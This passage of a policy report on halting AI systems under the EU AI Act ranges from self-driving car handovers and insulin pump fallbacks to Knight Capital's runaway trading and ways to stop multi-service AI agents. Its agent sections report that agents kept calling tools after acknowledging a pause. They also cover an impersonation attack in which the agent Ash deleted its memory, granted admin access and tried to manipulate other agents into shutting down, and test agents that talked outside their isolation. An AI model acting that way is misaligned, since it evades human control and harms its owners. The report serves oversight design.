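At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4.0 m/s², more than half a kilometre in total. If the system cannot continue past a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point. The car is meant to brake no harder than 4.0 m/s², but it may do so for a moment to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.

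The regulation also limits a car's speed according to how safely it can stop. A manufacturer may offer more than 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. In the AI Act, only the words "safe state" imply a similar limit, such as the one on our delivery robot at the level crossing.

The driver can switch the system off at any time by a deliberate action, such as a double press, but must be in control of the steering at that moment. The regulation requires this because a car at 130 km/h keeps moving after the system is switched off, whereas a machine with an emergency stop can be stopped with one blow of the hand because it then stands still. The regulation also lets the system weaken or suppress a driver's input that is about to cause a collision, which resembles the European Parliament's abandoned exception for harmful interference.

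After the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically enter a lesser mode that still controls its speed or steering. Emergency braking and other collision safeguards stay on. This rule restricts graceful degradation because a driver who believes the car is still steering when it is only holding its speed is in more danger than one who knows it is doing neither.

These figures come from the version in force since January 2023, and the regulation has since been amended. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists an adopted supplement on lane changes and the wording on engine starts. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a 2026 proposal on traffic rules and cooperation between approval authorities. Neither summary mentions a change to the 10 seconds or the 4.0 m/s².

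### What the newer rules for driverless cars change

A fully driverless car has no driver to hand over to, so it has to wind down on its own. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The rules include a new UN Regulation No 185, which covers vehicles from small passenger pods to buses and lorries.

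The new regulation relies less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). An amendment before the forum in June would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from No 157 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2026). Their makers would then have to justify their own timings instead of following the ten-second rule. This is sensible for vehicles that differ as much as a pod and a lorry, but it makes the authority more dependent on the manufacturer's evidence.

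In one table, the drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", but the change does not fix the circular definitions. In April 2026, SAE, the engineering body behind the levels of driving automation, pointed out that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches this condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs), which means that such a stop would count as a success on paper.

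The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, as adopted in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, require a car to stay stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Passengers must also have a way to request the manoeuvre, which is probably the closest thing to a stop button in EU car law. The request makes the automated system bring the car to a stop, rather than cutting the power. It therefore depends on a system that may be the reason the passenger wants to stop, or that may assess the situation wrongly, as the Cruise robotaxi's did.

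### An AI insulin pump

Stopping the software in AESIA's insulin pump example is fairly simple, because a doctor already checks every dose and can work it out without the software. But many modern pumps adjust the dose about every five minutes, and no doctor can approve each change through the night. Suppose an AI makes these adjustments, and the patient stops it at bedtime because its doses seem wrong.

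The pump could stop all insulin, keep delivering at the AI's last rate, or return to a preset "basal" rate, the steady background dose that a doctor has chosen for this patient. Assume that she needs 1 unit an hour to keep her blood sugar steady, and that each unit too many or too few eventually moves it by 2.5 mmol/L. A common target range is about 4 to 10. Ignoring meals and the delay before insulin acts, two hours on each option would have these effects:

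| Blood sugar when she presses stop | AI's last rate (units per hour) | No insulin | Last rate frozen | Preset basal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

Freezing the last rate is the least predictable of the three options, though it looks neutral. The AI set the rate to 3 units an hour for the next five minutes to bring down a high reading, and would have reduced it as her blood sugar fell. If that rate continues for two hours, her blood sugar falls to 2 mmol/L, low enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Freezing the rate also keeps the AI's most recent decision in effect, which may be what she wanted to stop.

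Stopping all insulin is safe only for a short time, because a pump normally delivers only fast-acting insulin and she has no long-acting insulin in her body. By the same arithmetic, a night without insulin would raise her blood sugar by about 20 mmol/L. She could also develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that can start within hours.

The preset rate is the best default because it is roughly right for most of the night and does not depend on the AI. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for medical devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically, uses the term "fallback mode" for this kind of arrangement. But the preset rate does not correct a high reading, and in the third row it leaves her blood sugar at 3.5 mmol/L, still too low. If she has exercised and needs only 0.6 units of insulin an hour, it gives her 0.8 units too many in two hours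 and lowers her blood sugar by another 2 mmol/L.

A simple rule would deal with part of this. The pump would sound an alarm and pause the insulin while the glucose sensor reads below 4, for no more than an hour at a time. This rule needs a working sensor, so if she stopped the AI because the sensor was faulty, the pump should ignore its readings and prompt her to do a finger-prick test.

Pressing stop does not remove insulin that the AI has already given, some of which will keep working for several hours. If the AI has just delivered 5 units by mistake, even the preset rate adds to an overdose. The screen should therefore show her recent doses and whether she needs to eat as soon as she presses stop. Her doctor also has to keep the preset rate up to date. After a year in which the AI made all the adjustments, that rate may have become wrong for her without anyone noticing.

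### Has a system in a degraded mode halted?

A provider could argue that a degraded mode satisfies Article 14(4)(e), because the clause requires "the system" to halt and that system is the AI. When the pump returns to its preset rate, the AI no longer influences the dose. A timer and a motor deliver the rate a doctor entered, and under the Act's preamble, software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the definition of AI. AESIA's separate continuity plan for the supported process fits this reading.

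One objection is that a system that keeps running has not been stopped. The patient bought the AI and the timer as a single pump, and that pump is still giving her insulin. Providers could also abuse the argument by calling almost any slightly reduced version of their product a degraded mode. Recital 75 gives the objection some support because it describes a fail-safe plan as interrupting the system's operation, not as continuing it with fewer functions.

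The objection is right about restricted function. An AI that may still adjust the dose within narrower limits is still operating. Narrowing the limits is an intervention, which point (e) lists separately from interrupting the system, so a provider that offers only narrower limits has not supplied a stop.

This argument is less convincing against a simple fallback, at least if three conditions hold. The AI must no longer influence what happens, including through a dose or limit it set earlier. It must not be able to take back control unless a person decides it should. The overseer must also be able to stop the fallback, since the preset rate may be wrong too. For the pump, that could mean switching it off and injecting insulin with a pen.

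Under Regulation No 157, the automated system is still driving during the minimum risk manoeuvre, so it has not halted yet. The regulation allows this because the manoeuvre must end with the car at a standstill and the system off, unless the driver takes over first. By analogy, an AI that helps with its own wind-down could be "coming to a halt" under Article 14, provided that the wind-down has a fixed end. An overseer who no longer trusts the AI should be able to reach the fallback without its help.

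## What does halting mean for software that makes decisions?

Most Annex III systems, unlike the gas network and the insulin pump, have no moving parts that must be brought to a safe position. They score exams, rank job applicants, or recommend whether to grant a loan, a visa or a benefit, and an operator can usually halt them in seconds by ending the program. The cases they were handling are harder to deal with, because some people are still waiting for a decision, some cases are half finished, and some decisions have already gone out as letters, payments or entries in another organisation's database.

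### What happens to the cases

New cases must stop reaching the AI, but people must still be able to apply. If stopping the AI also takes down a visa office's website, someone with a midnight deadline loses the chance to apply. The application form should therefore run separately from the AI and keep recording when each application arrives.

The provider has to decide whether the program finishes or aborts cases in progress when it is stopped. Letting it finish them makes sense before planned maintenance. But if the overseer stops the program because its outputs are wrong, finishing only adds more wrong outputs, so the program should drop those cases and put them back in the queue.

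Stopping a program halfway through a case can leave its records inconsistent. Granting aid to a family may take three database entries: one marks the application as decided, one deducts the money from the budget, and one puts a letter in the outgoing queue. If the program stops after the second entry, the money has left the budget but the family hears nothing, and nobody looks at the application again because it is marked as decided. A *transaction* prevents this by grouping the entries so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the program stops partway through, the database discards the entries already made, without any action by the AI. Each payment also needs a unique number so that the payment system can reject a duplicate when someone processes the case again.

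Rolling back a transaction cannot recall a letter that has already been posted. But there is often a delay between the AI's output and its effect, while the letter is still in the print queue or the payment is in a file that goes to the bank that night. The stop should hold these outputs too, because a system whose refusals keep going out for two days has hardly "come to a halt" under point (e) of Article 14(4). Correcting decisions that have already taken effect falls under point (d).

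Once someone has acted on an output, the office can only offset it with a new action, such as a refund after a payment or a letter withdrawing a refusal. Software engineers call this *compensation*. It does not restore the earlier situation, because the family may have borrowed money at high interest in the meantime. Compensation can also fail partway, so the office has to record which cases it has corrected.

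Other organisations may hold copies of the output. If a housing office imports aid decisions every night and uses them to set rents, it needs a notice listing the withdrawn decisions. The provider may also have copies in its training data, and if the next version of the AI is trained on the faulty decisions, it may learn the fault.

The office may want to do a *rollback*, which means returning to an earlier version of the program. This restores the software but does not correct the decisions already made. The old version must be able to read data that the new one has written, and it must still fit the current rules. A version from December may not include January's benefit rates. If the fault lies in the incoming data, the old version will make the same mistakes.

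Before changing or restarting anything, the office should save the program version, its settings, the queue, and the inputs and output of each case, because a restart can erase some of this evidence. AESIA expects high-risk systems to log what they proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. If the log also includes the time and the program version, the office can list the cases the fault may have affected. Otherwise, it might have to review months of decisions.

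### An aid office that makes 1,200 decisions an hour

AESIA uses the example of a system that proposes how much aid to grant to families in need. It recommends that an official validate every proposal before it takes effect. At 1,200 proposals an hour, spending even three minutes on each would keep 60 officials busy full time. An office with fewer staff may be tempted to let decisions take effect and review them afterwards. AESIA advises against this for high-risk systems, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse.

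Imagine an office that does it anyway. At 10:00 the provider installs an update that misaligns two tables, so the system assesses each family on the income of the family before it in the file. At 10:30 an official looks into a complaint and notices the error. Stopping the system takes another five minutes. By then it has made this many faulty decisions:

1,200 ÷ 60 × (30 + 5) = 700

The system made 600 of these decisions before anyone noticed the fault. An instant stop would have prevented only the last 100, while noticing the fault after ten minutes would have prevented 400. An alarm on the refusal rate would probably not have gone off, because the incomes were the same as usual but assigned to the wrong families. A simple check of the income used in each decision against the application form could have caught the fault within the first few cases.

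At 10:35 the 700 decisions might have reached these stages:

| Stage | Decisions | What a safe state requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, but no letter sent | 100 | Cancel the decision and return the application to the queue with its original date |
| Refusal sent | 250 | Withdraw the refusal in writing, so that the family does not have to appeal, and decide again by hand |
| Grant announced but not paid | 300 | Hold the payment, tell the family, and check the amount by hand before the payment date |
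| Emergency grant already paid | 50 | Check the amount, top up underpayments, and start no automatic recovery of overpayments |

Some of the 700 decisions will be right by chance, but the office cannot tell which until it checks them. The last row requires restraint because a family that received too much in good faith may already have spent it on rent. Demanding it back immediately could do more harm than the original error.

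All this takes staff who can decide cases by hand. An official who needs 12 minutes per case can handle 35 in a seven-hour day, so ten officials can check the 700 decisions in two days. But new applications keep arriving. The AI handles 9,600 in an eight-hour day, and matching that by hand would take about 274 officials, more than any office keeps in reserve.

The office therefore has to put urgent cases first, such as families about to lose their homes. If 2% of applications are urgent, six of the ten officials can handle the 192 that arrive each day. The other four can check 140 of the faulty decisions a day and finish in five days. All other applicants have to wait, which most families can tolerate for a week or so if the office tells them about the delay and later backdates the aid to the date of application. For longer stoppages the office needs another plan, such as a provisional payment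 under a simple rule. Once repaired, the AI could clear the backlog from each day of the stoppage in about eight extra hours, running overnight.

The ten officials also need written criteria, the authority to sign decisions, and a way to open the files without the AI. After the AI has proposed every amount for three years, some may no longer know how to calculate one. Deciding a few cases by hand every week would keep them in practice and give the office human decisions to compare with the AI's proposals.

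Restoring the previous day's version of the software could make most of this unnecessary, and would be sensible in this example because the update caused the fault. But nobody in the office is certain of that at 10:35, and a hasty rollback can make the problem worse.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Knight lost more than $460 million. The most detailed official account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

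Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code to replace Power Peg, and this code reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

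The morning of 1 August then went as follows:

- **8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began sending e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and, without the counter, kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already full. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit.
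- **The next 45 minutes:** Technicians looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. The eventual loss was more than $10 million for every minute of the fault. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

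Removing the new code was a mistake, because only that code kept the seven healthy servers from running Power Peg. It was a natural mistake, since the trouble had started on the first day the code was in use.

Knight should have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. The income check in the aid example similarly compares a system's output with its input.

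The aid office can avoid Knight's mistake by testing the old version on copies of that morning's applications before letting it decide anything. Families would wait somewhat longer, but the halted system would make no new errors in the meantime. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### The kill function in EU trading law

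Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". This is the most developed legal precedent for stopping software that makes decisions, although the AI Act mostly does not regulate algorithmic trading. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, notes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that AI trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act.

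Article 12, headed "Kill functionality", requires a firm to have an emergency means of immediately withdrawing any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, from every trading venue it uses. An unexecuted order is an offer to buy or sell that no one has yet accepted. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it withdraw one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest. A version number on every aid decision would similarly make it possible to withdraw only the decisions made by a faulty version.

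ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to combine switches and procedures across several systems instead of relying on one button. The firm may also need to act gradually to avoid disturbing the market. But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all the orders, or any subset of them, at once. This would also be a useful test for the AI Act's "similar procedure". An aid office could have separate switches for the AI, the letters and the payments, as long as one decision by the overseer activated them all.

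The regulation was still in use in February 2026, when ESMA published a non-binding briefing advising national authorities on how to check whether firms comply with it (ESMA, 2026). The 2017 answer may no longer be current, because ESMA changed several of its market answers and removed outdated material in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026). A firm should check the current version before relying on it.

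Two recommendations in ESMA's briefing would suit decision software. If a firm buys its trading algorithms, its contract should let it suspend them without the supplier's consent. An aid office that rents its AI as an online service needs the same right, because otherwise its overseer can only ask the provider to stop the system. To keep an algorithm from getting stuck in a loop, ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of the small orders against the customer's original order, a safeguard that Power Peg had lost.

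Article 12 alone would not have saved Knight. It covers orders that are still waiting, but it does not mention the program that keeps sending new ones, and cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through. A companion EU regulation for trading venues fills part of this gap by requiring stock exchanges to be able to suspend a member's access. An exchange must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This provides a second stop outside the firm, which works even when the firm's own systems have failed. In the aid example, the treasury paying the money could have a similar power to reject a batch of payments.

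Exchanges must also be able to revoke completed trades if their own trading system malfunctions. They must publish a cancellation policy covering timing, procedures and disputes, and must plan to resume trading within about two hours of a disruptive incident. The AI Act has no comparable rules on what to do with decisions already made or how soon the service must return.

### Where the trading analogy fails

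Trading law can focus on unexecuted orders because cancelling one usually leaves everybody roughly where they were. Even the harm from a completed trade is mostly financial, and Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, though at a terrible price. Many decisions under Annex III have no such remedy. A student who wrongly loses a visa in August may get it back in October, after her course has started. A job applicant whom our ranking program wrongly rejected may find that the supermarket has hired someone else. That person may have left another job to take the post, so giving it to the applicant would wrong someone who didn't cause the error.

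The losses also fall on different people. Knight bore most of its own loss and could watch it grow, so it had a strong reason to stop quickly. A visa office loses little when it wrongly refuses someone, and the applicant may never learn that a program was at fault. The office is therefore likely to notice errors later and hesitate longer before stopping the program, so it needs firmer rules than a trading firm about when to stop.

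Perez offers some evidence that rules are what is missing. He analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and examined what was lacking when a system could have been stopped but was not. For informational, economic and societal harms, the gap was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to stop the system, while for physical harms it was mostly technical. Two language models coded the incidents, so the exact proportions may be unreliable, but the pattern fits decision software, which is easy to switch off.

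When a decision is hard to repair, the provider has to make it possible to cancel it before it takes effect. The simplest way is to hold each output for a while, as in the earlier example of the rejection letters. In the aid example, a one-hour hold would have kept all 700 decisions inside the office until after the stop. A visa applicant who has waited three weeks will hardly notice another day, which gives an official time to read a sample of the refusals. The length of the hold should depend on how long it usually takes to notice a fault.

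An office can also plan a remedy for people it has wronged. A university could keep a few places open until it has checked its automated admissions, and a visa office could offer a fast track to anyone whose refusal it withdraws. To limit delays, a visa office could hold only the refusals and send approvals at once. An employer would have to hold both offers and refusals, because an offer to one candidate is in effect a refusal to the others.

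## How can an AI agent that acts through several services be halted?

Suppose the supermarket replaces its ranking program with an AI agent that also e-mails candidates, books interviews in the store managers' calendars and passes rescheduling requests to a second agent. The new system uses accounts on other companies' services, so switching off one computer does not stop everything the system has started.

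A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the ordinary program that turns this text into actions. The program sends the model a request, such as to assess an application, and processes the reply. If the reply calls for a tool, for instance to send an e-mail, the program runs the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is done. A stop is easier to design because only the program can carry out these actions, and ordinary software can block them whatever the model's output.

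### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect it. Agents become high-risk on the same grounds as other software. Our agent screens job applicants, which is an Annex III use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so the agent stays high-risk even if the recruiter approves every invitation.

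Responsibility for the stop button is harder to assign when a supermarket's recruiter connects a general office assistant to the job applications and asks it for the best twenty. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents, argues that the company behind the assistant has the provider's obligations. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to Article 25, under which anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The supermarket would then have to supply the stop button. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) considers it unsettled whether a company can avoid high-risk status just by describing a narrower purpose.

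Article 25 seems the better answer if the company has clearly ruled out recruitment, but not if its advertisements show the assistant sorting CVs. A supermarket that becomes the provider also has a practical problem, because the model runs on another company's machines.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What continues |
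|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses access to, say, the calendar | The program may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops | The model stays available, and the program can start again elsewhere |
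| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The model has nothing to run on | Work on other machines |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment goes dead | Work on other machines, while the logs may be damaged |

Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed. Perez also notes that control over processors is mostly theoretical today, because export rules govern who may acquire chips, not what the owner runs on them.

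For the recruiter, the interfaces are the best place to start, because the supermarket controls them and blocking them affects only this agent. Shutting down the model's servers would also cut off other customers. The processors and the power supply matter more for a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

In a footnote, Perez adds a seventh place, the channel between agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages through a shared software repository, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Halting such a group may require closing that channel. The supermarket has a small version of this problem, because its stop has to reach the second agent and any requests still waiting for that agent.

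### Stopping the recruitment agent midway

At 11:20 the recruiter notices that the agent has been filling a cashier's job using the requirements for a delivery driver. He presses stop. The 400 applications are at these stages:

| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Not yet read | 180 |
| Scored, but nothing sent | 170 |
| Invitation waiting in the mail service until noon | 12 |
| Request to send an invitation under way, no reply yet | 8 |
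| Invitation delivered | 30 |

If the recruiter only stopped the model, the 12 waiting invitations would still go out at noon. A better stop has six steps:

1. Block new actions. A simple program between the agents and the services refuses every further request. This comes first because the agent is sending two invitations a minute.
2. Withdraw the credentials. The supermarket revokes both agents' passwords and access tokens, in case one of them has a route around the block. The staff who clean up need a separate account, or they will lock themselves out too.
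3. Settle the pending calls. Staff delete the 12 waiting invitations and look up the 8 open requests in the mail service's records. Suppose five went out and three did not.
4. Preserve the logs. Staff copy the records of the model's replies, the program's actions and the services' responses before anyone restarts or shuts down a server.
5. Compensate for completed actions. There are now 35 invited candidates to deal with.
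6. Confirm that nothing still runs. Staff check each service for open sessions, scheduled jobs and working tokens, and look again after noon.

It is better to have good logs already than to delay the halt to copy them. Copying them first is reasonable, since they are the easiest thing to lose, but if it takes ten minutes, the agent invites another 20 people in the meantime. Under Joshi's rule, the program records an action with outside effects before performing it, so even after a crash the log shows everything that may have happened.

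The third step should not be rushed, because a missing reply does not mean that an e-mail failed, and sending it again may produce a duplicate. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, or if repeating it would have no further effect.

In the fifth step, the supermarket could keep the 35 interviews rather than cancel them, because the candidates did nothing wrong and some may have taken a day off work. It could also interview suitable people whom the agent passed over. The other 365 applications go back to the recruiter with their original dates and without the agent's scores.

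### When "cancelled" does not mean stopped

Many developers build agents on frameworks that come with a cancel function. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used ones, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, by cancelling a run while a tool was working and recording whether the tool's action still took effect. The action could still take effect in all six. In five, this happened when the tool ran in a separate thread, a common arrangement for slow tasks. In the sixth, a JavaScript version of LangGraph, it happened with ordinary code. In such cases, the recruiter would see "cancelled" on the screen even though the candidate would still get the e-mail.

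Pausing for approval had a similar fault. Five of the frameworks can wait for a human decision before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the wait, before a refusal could prevent it. When Khan had real models drive unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. He designed those tasks himself, and in more natural customer-service tasks the fault did not appear because the models made their changes one at a time. Pausing this way is still a poor basis for a legal safeguard, because whether the stop works depends on how the model plans its work.

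Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every outside action must pass through. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the services, such as a password for an old mail server that someone forgot to revoke.

Joshi found a similar fault in his own program. In three trials, he interrupted a 30-second command. Each time, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion. His rule is that the program must not start any tool or send any request to the model after a stop, so it has to check for a stop before each one. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that handles interruptions at four points: after the model has made a plan, just before each tool starts, while a tool runs, and before the next request to the model.

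Asking the model to stop is less reliable than any of this. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks in which the user added to, changed or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, fails an agent that acknowledges a pause but keeps calling tools. The overseer should therefore check the tool log rather than the agent's reply to see whether it has stopped.

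### Proving that the agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the sixth step is difficult. Even after a cancellation has been acknowledged, the token revoked and the program has exited, a queue at another company may still hold a message that will lead to an action later. Checking the services one by one can also miss a message, because the mail service may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends the message, and the calendar may report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives.

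Their protocol first withdraws the agent's authority centrally, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then blocks actions that rely on the old authority and accounts for whatever it accepted earlier. The services' records of messages between them must also match. In their tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through when the controller only cancelled the task, or when it withdrew the authority but the services had no barriers. The service rejected the action when the authority was withdrawn and the barriers were in place. The test suite had only 17 planned outcomes, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it measures reliability in everyday use.

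The protocol returns one of three results: stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate. If a service cannot report what it is doing, the result is indeterminate, and waiting longer does not change it to stopped. Likewise, if the calendar company cannot tell the supermarket whether a booking is still in progress, the supermarket's screen should show that this is unknown, and someone should check by hand.

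The protocol also lets work continue if it has another valid basis. If the second agent also reschedules meetings for the finance department, the supermarket can withdraw the agent's authority over interviews and leave its other work alone. Shutting the agent down completely would be simpler, but the finance department would lose a service unrelated to the fault.

### Holding back actions and undoing them

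An agent is easiest to stop before it has sent anything. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to whole tasks. Its system lets an agent change a copy of the local files and holds its outgoing messages and other external actions in an outbox. The system then checks the complete task and either releases everything or discards it. In tests on 45 workflows that contained a forbidden action, ordinary execution let the action through every time, methods based on existing defences caught 14 in time, and Cordon caught all 45. In separate tests, the typical rollback took about four thousandths of a second.

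With such an outbox, stopping the recruitment agent would mostly mean discarding unsent invitations. But the agent can't hold them all until the end of the task, because it needs the candidates' answers to book interviews. It could release them in batches of ten, for example, with a check before each batch. If the recruiter caught an error before the next release, he would have at most one faulty batch to correct.

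Several research systems prepare in advance to compensate for actions that have already taken effect, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two. When SagaLLM plans a task, it works out a compensating action for each step, and it runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions. Reverse order makes sense for technical work, where later changes build on earlier ones. In recruitment, undoing every step automatically would cancel interviews that candidates have already arranged their week around, so a person should decide what to reverse.

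*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and looks up the matching compensating action. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky because a tool may lack a compensating action when its effects can't be undone, as with sending an e-mail. It would be safer to treat every unmatched tool as irreversible until someone has confirmed that it only reads data. The tool's own label is weak evidence of this. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allows a tool to be labelled read-only but includes a warning against trusting the label unless it comes from a trustworthy source.

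Services could make an agent's actions easier to undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that, along with the result of an action, they return the conditions for undoing it, including any deadline. If a hotel's booking system reported that the supermarket could cancel an interview room free of charge until 2 p.m., staff would know to deal with that booking before the others.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent restarted from a saved copy may repeat external actions unless the system has recorded which ones it has already taken. If the recruiter restored our agent to its state at 11:00, the agent might invite the same people twice. The paper also describes Planarian, which restores local data from a copy and runs recorded compensating actions for changes elsewhere. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed.

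*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and says that the ability to undo external effects is even rarer.

### Permissions that expire

Revoking a permission works only if the order arrives, so the agent's permissions should also expire unless they are renewed, as suggested earlier for the ranking program.

The lifetime of such a permission is a compromise. Suppose a permission lasts *L* minutes and a separate service renews it every *r* minutes. Once renewals end, the agent can act for at most *L* more minutes, and an outage of the renewal service shorter than *L* − *r* does no harm. At two invitations a minute:

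| Permission lasts | Renewal | Further invitations at most | Outage the agent can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | every 2 minutes | 20 | 8 minutes |
| 1 minute | every 20 seconds | 2 | 40 seconds |

The shorter setting is reasonable for recruitment, where an unnecessary pause does little harm. The overseer's stop should still revoke the permission immediately, with expiry as a backup.

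Revoking a permission or letting it expire works only if the service checks the permission at the moment it acts. A mail service that has already accepted 12 invitations for noon may not check again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that revoking an agent's original credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, so the stop does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Zhu and Wang warn, however, that revoking one token can leave derived tokens and accepted work intact. The supermarket should test what revocation stops in each service it uses.

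Perez describes proposals for processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed their licence. This could halt a model even if its operator refused to act. How well it worked would depend on who decided whether to renew the licence and what evidence they had.

### Checking who sent the stop command

An AI agent receives messages from strangers, so letting anyone stop it is riskier than letting anyone stop an escalator, where the person pressing the button is standing next to it. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone with a plausible request is as easy to hijack as it is to halt.

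In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave an agent named Ash an owner, Chris, and let other people talk to it on the chat platform Discord. One of them asked for sensitive information and did not get it. He then changed his display name to "Chris". This failed in the same channel because Ash checked his user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and mistook him for its owner. Ash complied with his requests to shut down the system, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give him administrative access.

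Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. The paper suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, but notes that this helps only on Discord. This fix also leaves the agent to judge who is giving the order. Perez would instead use a separate mechanism to verify the sender and carry out the stop, and the agent would be unable to interfere with it. At the supermarket, the recruiter would log in to a control page, and a chat message saying "stop" would have no special authority.

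Most of the damage in this case came from the deletion and the change of administrator, and a shutdown alone would have been only a nuisance. A provider could therefore let any logged-in member of the personnel department pause the agent, but require a second check before anyone deletes data, changes the overseer or restarts the agent. If pausing also required a code from a phone, the recruiter could not stop the agent after leaving that phone at home.

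Commands from other agents need the same checks. In another experiment from the paper, someone persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that this person could edit. After the person added a "security test day" to the document, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

### What companies disclose about their stop functions

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with the developers. For 20 of them, the documentation described a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop option although they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

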